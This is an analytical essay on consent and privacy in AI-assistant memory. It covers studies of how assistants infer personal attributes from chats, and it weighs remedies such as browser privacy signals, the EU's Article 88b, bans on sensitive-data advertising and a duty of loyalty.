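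In one example from the simulations, a user mentions changing shifts. The assistant saves this and, in a later conversation, answers on the assumption that the user does shift work. The user confirms it and adds a detail, which the assistant also saves. The assistant has gradually turned a hint into a definite fact without asking a direct question. About 38% of the assistant's replies carried something forward from an earlier conversation. When the researchers removed every such mention of an attribute, later disclosures of it fell by about twice as much as the effect on the next message alone would predict.

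Refusing to answer didn't reliably protect the simulated users. In one version of the experiment, they had instructions never to state or confirm an attribute. Users without health insurance then declined to discuss the subject 14 percentage points more often than users who had it. After a refusal, the model's next guess shifted towards "not covered", which made it right more often for users without insurance and wrong more often for users with it. Correcting a wrong guess revealed the true value, but if a user left the guess uncorrected, the system often saved it and guessed it again.

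The researchers also ran a pilot with eight real people, who each had 30 conversations about their own lives. The researchers told them not to state any of eight attributes, including age, occupation and place of birth. The assistant's access to its notes switched on or off every five conversations. By the end, the model had correctly inferred between three and six of the eight attributes for each person. Across all participants, 31 correct inferences first appeared while memory was on and 7 while it was off. Seven of the eight people had at least one attribute that they didn't remember stating.

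The pilot had so few participants that it shows the direction of the effect much better than its size, but it does suggest that the pattern isn't purely a product of simulation.

These results complicate the idea of asking again. If an assistant asks Marta to confirm that she has back trouble, a yes confirms it, a no corrects the record, and a refusal to answer may be a clue. But the experiment tested refusals within a conversation, not a separate "reject" button. A provider could discard a rejected conclusion and keep no record of the rejection, so the user's answer could not influence later guesses. In two of the models, instructing the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes also reduced exposure to about the level without memory, while keeping most of the improvement in its answers.

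A change in the underlying model is also a good reason to ask for consent again. Kaneko and colleagues gave the same finished records to two stronger models. Exposure from the records made with memory rose from 59.3% to 66.3% with one and 64.8% with the other. Someone who agreed to memory when the assistant could infer little from it may therefore have a more revealing profile after an upgrade, even if they have typed nothing new.

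### Whether a better notice would help

Solove reviews the research and finds little evidence that better-written privacy notices would work. In one experiment, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people versions of a privacy notice that varied in simplicity. Simplifying the notice had essentially no effect on what people understood, how much they were willing to disclose or what rights they expected to have. Aleecia McDonald and colleagues compared several notice formats and found that readers could not reliably understand a company's practices from any of them.

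False beliefs about privacy policies make informed consent harder. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of respondents wrongly thought that a privacy policy means a company keeps everything it collects about them confidential. Someone who believes this has little reason to read the policy, however clear it is.

These studies all concern notices that describe a company's practices in general terms. The Reflective Layer instead showed people conclusions about themselves and the messages those conclusions were based on. Participants used it to make specific judgments. One saw that the tool had mistaken a single request for a lasting habit, and wanted to tell it that it was wrong. People engaged with the display as they seldom do with a privacy policy, but the study did not test whether it improved anyone's decisions about memory.

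Such a display can't replace a notice at the start, because it needs a history to work from. Before asking for consent, a provider could still show a new user an example, such as the sick-leave email followed by the conclusions about health and pressure at work. That would tell people what kind of thing an assistant can infer, though not what it will infer about them. Wang and colleagues consider it an open question whether people would behave differently if they saw what a conversation could reveal.

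The provider also has to say where the contents of such a display come from. If it generates the display separately, as Monteiro's team did, users will learn what a model could conclude and may mistake this for a list of what the company holds.

### Why a deleted conclusion can return

Suppose Marta deletes both the note about her back and the April conversation it came from. Over the following weeks she asks her assistant about standing desks, flats with a lift and trains where she can walk around, without mentioning her back in any of these messages.

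A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what they reveal together. Say that one person in ten has a bad back, so the odds before seeing any evidence are 1 to 9. Say also that people with bad backs are four times as likely as others to ask about standing desks, three times as likely to ask about lifts and three times as likely to ask about moving around on trains. If the clues are independent, we can multiply the odds by each of these ratios:

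1/9 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1 that Marta has a bad back, a probability of 80%. If she deletes the question about desks as well, the odds fall to 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, or 50%. Each deletion makes the conclusion less certain, but no single message contains it. In reality the clues would overlap, so each would add somewhat less. A language model has the same evidence, though it doesn't do this calculation explicitly.

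Her assistant's own answers, such as the plan for Porto, can be evidence too if she leaves them in her history.

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, tested something similar, but with outsiders drawing conclusions from an assistant's messages. They created ten fictional users and gave an assistant notes about each one's life, including records that pointed to a sensitive attribute such as diabetes, pregnancy or debt. The assistant then answered routine requests about hotels, meals and travel. Another model played the recipient and guessed the attribute from the reply alone. A reply for a user with diabetes might ask the travel organiser for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast.

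When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. The recipient's first guess was still right more often than for users without the sensitive records, by 21.0, 14.6 and 13.0 percentage points respectively. The researchers generated five replies for each case and counted it as a leak if any of them gave the attribute away, so a single reply would reveal less.

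They also removed the name of each attribute from the notes but left the other details. GPT-6.1-Sol's first guess was then correct in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% before. The test was not especially demanding, since one edited record no longer mentioned diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitors. But a user who deletes the entry "has diabetes" and overlooks the shopping list leaves much the same clues.

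Turning memory off may not prevent these inferences either, if the provider keeps the chats. In Kaneko's simulations, the record revealed more than half of the attributes even when the assistant never used it during a conversation, so anyone with access to such a record could infer them later.

### People who never agreed to anything

An assistant can also infer something about Alice's manager from her email. If she feels she has to work with a fever, the manager may be demanding or may have complained about an earlier absence. The manager isn't part of the conversation and sees no notice about memory.

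The same happens whenever people ask for advice about their families. If Marta writes that her sister can't help with the deposit after getting divorced, the assistant learns about the sister's marriage and can guess at her finances. Some conclusions about the user are also conclusions about other people. Seven of the 24 attributes in Kaneko's study describe the whole household, including its income. Anyone who can infer both Marta's income and her household's can subtract one from the other to estimate what the people she lives with earn.

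Participants in the Reflective Layer study were least willing to share conclusions about relationships, so they seemed to recognise this problem, or at least to be more protective of such information. Some also found conclusions in their profile that came from questions another person had asked on the same account, and only the account holder could find them there.

Other people's consent can also affect someone whom nobody has mentioned. Barocas and Nissenbaum use the example of the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A few had told the company by signing up for its baby shower registry. Analysts studied what those women bought, then looked for the same pattern in the records of customers who had not signed up. The information volunteered by this small group let Target infer which other customers were pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this "the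 tyranny of the minority".

Refusing consent protects people less the more closely those who agree resemble everyone else. A language model may be able to infer personal details without a group of consenting users, because it has already learned from its training data how people with a given illness or job tend to write. Marta could avoid mentioning her bad back and still reveal it by asking the questions that people with bad backs ask.

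Requiring the sister's consent every time Marta mentions her would make little sense. People have always discussed their relatives with friends and doctors, and an assistant that had to ask first would be almost useless for family problems. But Marta's consent can't justify everything a provider might do with what she says. She can reasonably let her assistant remember the divorce for when she next asks about the deposit, but she has no authority to let the provider build a profile of her sister or use the divorce to choose adverts for her.

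The sister would also find it hard to object. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, EU law gives people only limited rights over inferences, and she would have to suspect that a profile existed before she could use them.

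## Browser signals, limits on use and other ways to protect choice

Marta would not learn from a better-written notice what her assistant will conclude, and her sister would not see it. Reformers have instead proposed a single choice that the browser passes on to every site, bans on particular uses of data, questions that appear when something sensitive comes up, and a legal duty on companies to act in their users' interests. To work for assistant memory, a measure should cover what the assistant infers as well as what people type. It should also protect people who never open the settings, and someone outside the company should be able to check that it works.

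### How a browser signal works

When a browser requests a page, it sends the server a few lines of text called headers. One header lists the user's preferred languages, so a site can reply in Portuguese without asking. A privacy signal is another header. With Global Privacy Control (GPC) switched on, the browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests, including requests to advertising companies. A site therefore receives the visitor's choice before it would need to show a banner.

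An earlier signal, Do Not Track, worked in the same way. Some browsers introduced it more than 15 years ago, and users could switch it on with one click, but the advertising industry ignored it, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. Klonick correctly attributes the failure partly to the lack of enforcement, but also wrongly blames browsers for not adopting the signal. Advertisers stood to lose money if they obeyed the signal, and they risked nothing by ignoring it. Microsoft also gave them an argument in 2012 when it decided to switch the signal on by default in Internet Explorer, because a setting that users had not chosen was poor evidence of what they wanted.

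In the late 2010s the European Parliament tried to make a similar signal binding through the ePrivacy Regulation, which never became law. Germany created a legal framework for services that store a person's consent choice for each site, but an ordinance let sites ignore these services. The federal data protection commissioner had certified only one by June 2026.

GPC has done better because some American laws require companies to obey it. California's privacy act gives people the right to stop companies selling their personal data, and its regulations require businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request to stop selling it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Several other states, including Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon, now recognise GPC. In *Can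 we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?*, Zimmeck, who founded GPC, counts at least 385,000 websites that have implemented it and says that California will require every browser to offer such a setting from 2027.

GPC can only be used to refuse, which is enough in California, where companies may sell data until someone objects. EU law already treats silence as a refusal, so there the signal would mainly serve as a request to stop asking. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) concludes that in some situations a site that receives the signal need not show a banner. But GPC could not remove all banners by itself because, as Rijo explains in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026), the cookie rule covers storage on the device whether or not anyone later sells the data. Another signal, Advanced Data Protection Control, also lets people consent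 to particular companies using their data for particular purposes. The Vienna University of Economics developed it with noyb and other groups.

### Article 88b and the fight over it

The Commission's proposed Article 88b would have made privacy signals binding across the EU. PPC Land reports that sites and apps would have had two years to start letting people give or refuse consent automatically, and browser makers, except small and medium-sized ones, would have had four years to build in the setting. Sites and apps would have had to respect people's choices once technical standards existed. People could still have consented to individual sites and purposes. News media would have been exempt because the Commission didn't want to endanger the advertising that pays for journalism.

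The EU's data protection authorities supported the idea in February 2026, but the Council's draft of 18 June dropped it. Germany, France and Poland had pushed for its removal, according to noyb. The position member states agreed in October also leaves it out, Rijo reports, so whether it becomes law now depends on Parliament and the negotiations that follow.

Google argued against the article in a lobbying paper. It said that about 70% of European web users consent when individual sites ask them. When Apple introduced a standard prompt for tracking by iPhone apps, about 78% of people refused. Google's explanation is that people can judge what they get in return from a site they know, but default to no when asked about every site they might ever visit. It cited an estimate that browser-level consent would cut consent rates by 60% to 65% and cost European businesses €40 billion to €50 billion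 a year. A cut of that size would reduce the 70% to about 25% to 28%.

Implement Consulting Group produced the estimate for Google. noyb calls the figures far-fetched because they are based on a central off switch, whereas Article 88b would have let people make exceptions for sites they trust. This is a fair objection to the size of the estimate, but consent would probably still fall substantially, because making exceptions takes effort and few participants in the banner experiments used detailed settings.

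Zimmeck replies that publishers earn only about 4% more from targeted adverts than from contextual or generic ones. Both this figure and the €40 billion to €50 billion could be roughly right, because the first measures what publishers earn by showing adverts and the second measures the revenue advertisers would lose. Google's finding that advertising space without consent sells for 50% to 60% less does conflict with Zimmeck's figure. But advertisers can currently buy space with consent instead, and the gap might narrow if space with consent became scarce. Zimmeck also points out that no American state with GPC has seen its advertising market disrupted. This is only mildly reassuring, since users there have had to find a browser or extension that supports the signal.

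noyb and Google both expect browser signals to produce many more refusals, but they disagree about what those refusals would mean. noyb says that only 3% to 10% of people want tracking, so it would see users getting what they want. Google would see people refusing something they would accept in context, and it cites a survey for the CNIL in which 69% of users did not make the same choice on every service. In Farronato's experiment, most responses to neutral banners accepted everything, which doesn't fit noyb's account well, and choices varied much more between people than between sites, which doesn't fit Google's well. A single browser choice still left people better off than any banner.

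Google's legal objection, which is harder to answer, is that consent must be specific and informed, and nobody can be informed about millions of sites at once. Lewiatan, a Polish employers' confederation, accepts that a signal can refuse consent across all sites but doubts that it can validly give it. Refusal doesn't have to be specific or informed, so the objection doesn't rule out a signal that only refuses and leaves individual sites to ask for consent. Google also called the approach a "proven-failed architecture" in a formal submission quoted in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026). If that refers to Do Not Track, the comparison is weak, because Article 88b would have supplied the legal force that Do Not Track lacked.

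Publishers worried about who would control the consent setting. News Media Europe's *Digital Fitness Check* (2026) warns that central settings would create new gatekeepers. Bertelsmann, the German media group, adds that browser makers often have advertising businesses and could word the choice to suit themselves. The exemption for news media did not satisfy publishers, because their adverts depend on data from sites that would have had to obey the signal. In Google's example, an advert for running shoes in *Die Welt* relies on the reader's earlier visit to a site about running clubs. Google makes the most widely used browser and would have been one of the gatekeepers Bertelsmann fears, but it still lobbied against the article, presumably because it expected to lose more from refusals than it would gain from controlling the setting.

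On 10 September, 19 consumer groups, digital rights organisations, businesses and academic bodies asked the EU's Irish presidency to restore the article, and asked members of Parliament to build a compromise from amendments already proposed. The presidency did not restore it. noyb's *Open Letter* (2026) presents the signatories' case: browsers already tell sites which language people prefer, and misleading banners can make refusal impossible for people who are less comfortable with technology. The signatories also oppose much of the rest of the Omnibus, according to their campaign site, Kill the Cookie Banner.

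### What a signal could tell an assistant

A browser signal is useful to websites because they often can't identify their visitors. Marta logs in to her assistant, so her account can store her answer about memory, and her browser doesn't need to send it with every message. A signal could still give the same answer to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and any assistant she tries later, before they start building a profile of her.

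People use GPC to tell companies not to sell or share their personal data. It might stop the provider passing Marta's details to advertisers, but it would leave memory on, because an assistant that uses what it knows about her bad back to plan her trip need not share anything. A signal designed for assistants would have to distinguish between uses, so that Marta could allow memory for better answers and refuse it for adverts and model training.

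It would also need a rule for conflicts, a problem Bertelsmann raised about Article 88b. Suppose Marta turns memory on in March, and in April she buys a laptop whose browser sends a refusal. Her phone app sends no signal. The provider could ignore her notes on the laptop, stop using them everywhere or delete them. A sensible rule might be to follow the general signal unless the user has made a deliberate choice about that provider. Memory that was on by default should not count as a deliberate choice, or providers could use their defaults to cancel the signal. Lewiatan's complaint that browser settings are outdated in a world of apps and AI interfaces has some force here, because the phone's operating system would have to send the signal too.

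A signal to refuse a particular use, such as advertising, could cover inferences about the user as well as facts the user typed. But it would protect people who never touch the setting only if the law made refusal the default. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an assistant's profile of a user is usually stored on a server and, as Google points out, a browser has no access to what happens there.

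### Bans that apply even when people agree

A law could instead ban some uses of memory, whatever the user has clicked. It might forbid providers from using remembered health details for advertising. Marta's assistant could then plan short walks because of her back, but the provider could not use that detail to choose an advert for a standing desk.

EU law already allows for such bans. The GDPR lets the EU or a member state decide that a person's consent cannot lift the prohibition on processing special-category data. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with such data, even to users who consent. That ban probably doesn't cover Marta's conversations, because the act defines an online platform as a service that shares users' content with the public. Lawmakers could extend the ban to assistants.

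Klonick wants limits of this kind to replace cookie banners. She argues that banners have become "the ceiling rather than the floor" of privacy protection. Regulators can point to them as proof of action, and companies that have paid for compliance systems would rather keep the rules they know. By one estimate she cites, Europeans spend 575 million hours a year on banners, or about an hour and a quarter per person. She would ban invasive practices such as real-time bidding and cross-site profiling, and enforce the GDPR's rules that companies may collect only the data they need and use it only for stated purposes.

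She also rejects attempts to repair consent. Her article replies to the law professors Robin Bradley Kar and Xiaowei Yu, who want courts to examine what privacy terms say and refuse to enforce any that waive fundamental rights. Klonick thinks this would prolong the ritual of agreeing to terms that nobody reads. She may be right about banners, but her approach overlaps with theirs, because a right that people cannot waive also limits what companies may do even when people consent.

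Her claim that banners prevent better laws is hard to test, since nobody knows what lawmakers would have done without them. Some of her own evidence counts against it. She credits banners with making tracking visible to ordinary people, which helped build support for the GDPR and California's privacy law. The Digital Services Act also passed when banners were widespread.

Abolishing cookie banners could leave people with less protection than they have now. No EU law requires banners, so lawmakers could either keep the cookie rule and forbid sites to ask for consent, which would make advertising cookies illegal, or drop the consent requirement, which would let sites set those cookies without asking. Klonick proposes ending the consent mandates and opening "an entirely new conversation" about regulation. Until a new law passed, companies might face few specific limits on tracking, although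 the GDPR would still apply to personal data.

The Omnibus gives some reason to worry about this gap. Klonick hoped in 2025 that the reform would be a chance to get rid of banners, but a year later the Council had rejected the main proposed replacement. Business groups also complain about consent fatigue, but they want a different remedy. Lewiatan would let companies store and read data on people's devices on the basis of legitimate interests. Privacy advocates and advertisers might agree on repeal and then fight over the replacement, so it would be safer to pass the bans in the same law. Assistant memory has hardly any consent screens to abolish, so lawmakers could start with the bans.

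The effect of a ban on health-based adverts would depend on its wording. If it covered only adverts based on entries labelled as health data, companies could still use the assistant's conclusion that Marta needs a lift. A ban on any advert chosen because of something that indicates illness would prevent this, whether or not the assistant wrote the conclusion down. Companies and regulators would still argue about what indicates illness. An advert for flats with lifts is unremarkable while Marta is asking about flats, but more suspicious two weeks later, when she is asking about a school trip.

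Outsiders could test such a ban without seeing the profile, because users see the adverts. Suppose researchers open 200 accounts and mention back pain once in half of them, chosen at random. A week later, they ask the same question about packed lunches from every account. If adverts for ergonomic chairs appear in 30 of the 100 accounts that mentioned pain and in 4 of the other 100, the difference is probably not due to chance. The test would miss uses that users can't see, such as passing the profile to an insurer.

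A ban also protects people who do nothing, but it takes a choice away from those who would welcome a targeted advert for a better chair. Google has warned that websites will put up paywalls if advertising becomes less profitable, and the same could happen with free assistants. The loss should be much smaller if the ban covers only health and other sensitive subjects and still allows contextual adverts.

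### Asking closer to the event

A provider can also ask for consent when there is something specific to ask about. Claude's notice about sensitive topics is an early example. The risk is that these requests would become cookie banners inside the conversation.

Dash's data on ChatGPT give a rough idea of how many prompts people would see. A prompt before every saved entry would have meant about 32 per person over at least 90 days of active use. Prompts only for entries with special-category data would have meant roughly two per person, but including entries about a person's feelings, wishes or beliefs would have raised that to about 16.

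A narrow trigger therefore avoids most of the repetition but misses hints such as the need for a lift. Broadening the trigger catches more of these hints, but users see more prompts and are more likely to tire of them. Even the broadest trigger can't produce a prompt about a conclusion that the model never writes down.

The provider also has to decide what happens when someone ignores the prompt. Saving the memory anyway would repeat the old cookie banner trick of treating continued use as agreement. Not saving it protects inattentive users, though they may later wonder why the assistant didn't save something.

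Assistants could limit repeat requests for consent more easily than websites can. News Media Europe calls compulsory waiting periods after a refusal unworkable, because a site would have to identify the visitor's device persistently to remember the answer. An assistant can store the refusal in the user's account. Bertelsmann objects that companies may need to ask again when a service changes materially. That objection would still apply to assistants, but a rule could permit a new question about a substantial change.

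Three other measures need fewer interruptions:

| Measure | When repetition returns | Which inferences it reaches | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable profile | If the provider keeps sending reminders to check it | Those on display | No protection |
| Expiry date | If the provider asks before each deletion | Those that depend on the deleted data | Old data disappear |
| Conversation without memory | If the assistant asks at the start of every chat | Those that need information from that chat | No protection, unless this is the default |

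A readable profile lets people correct mistakes, and the Reflective Layer showed that some find it interesting to look at their profile, though that interest may fade after the first visit. The profile also has to be complete, and users can't tell whether it is.

Expiry dates require much less effort from people. The entry "User is moving from Lisbon to Porto in June" could be deleted in July without Marta doing anything. ChatGPT's newer memory would instead rewrite the entry in the past tense, which keeps it accurate but doesn't delete it. Automatic deletion also has risks, because an assistant that forgets a gluten allergy after 90 days could recommend an unsuitable bakery. Different kinds of information need different expiry periods, and the chats an entry came from would have to expire with it.

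A conversation without memory adds nothing to the user's profile, but the user has to choose it before saying anything revealing. A provider could instead start every chat without memory and offer a "remember this" button throughout. Marta could then discuss her back before deciding whether the assistant should remember it. People who never pressed the button would get an assistant that remembered less, which is one reason a provider might resist. Tools such as Attribution Shield, which rewords a message before the user sends it, act even earlier, but the user has to install them.

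Researchers could use test accounts to check the prompts and see whether expired facts still come up, but they could not tell whether the provider has deleted those facts.

### A duty of loyalty

Most companies can pursue their own interests as long as they obey the law and keep their promises. Doctors and lawyers have stricter obligations, because their patients and clients have to trust them with sensitive information and can't easily judge their work. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty that would bar companies from designing products or using data against the interests of the people who trusted them. Klonick explains that these proposals start from the fact that users cannot meaningfully negotiate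 over privacy.

A duty of loyalty fits an assistant better than it fits most websites, because people confide in assistants and ask them for advice. Suppose Marta asks hers to choose between two flats, and the agency offering the one without a lift pays the provider a commission. If the assistant ignores her health and recommends that flat, the provider may not have broken any ban on health-based adverts, but it would still have betrayed her trust. The duty can cover harms like this that lawmakers did not think to list. It applies whether the assistant read a saved note about her needs or worked them out during the conversation, and she would not have to change any settings to benefit.

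Lina Khan and David Pozen, two other American law professors, criticised Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that a doctor can usually earn a living by serving patients well, but the interests of a company that depends on advertising constantly conflict with those of its users. Its directors also have duties to shareholders. A law could put users first, but it would have to specify how much advertising a loyal company may show and how far it may personalise the ads. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would make the existing business model look respectable and distract lawmakers from limiting the companies' power. Klonick makes much the same complaint about banners.

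The conflict is less severe, but still present, when people pay for the assistant. A provider may still want users to spend more time with the assistant or find it harder to leave, and a detailed memory helps with both.

Providers could also use a duty of loyalty as an excuse to collect more data. A provider that must act in Marta's best interests can argue that it needs to know about her health, finances and family to work out what those interests are. Richards and Hartzog's loyalty rule would therefore work better with strict limits on collection, such as the GDPR's requirement that, by default, companies process only the data necessary for each purpose. Regulators could use that requirement to ask whether memory should be on from the start.

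Outsiders would find disloyalty hard to prove. In Marta's case, they would need to know about the commission and whether it affected the recommendation. They could compare recommendations across test accounts, but a bad recommendation may be a mistake rather than a sign of disloyalty. Courts or regulators would need the power to inspect contracts, instructions to the model and internal tests, much as medical regulators can examine a doctor's records.

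A duty of loyalty to Marta would do little to protect her sister. The most helpful advice about the deposit might use everything Marta has said about the divorce, and a loyal assistant would have no obvious reason to leave any of it out. A ban on using such details for advertising could protect both sisters, as long as it covered information about other people as well as the account holder.
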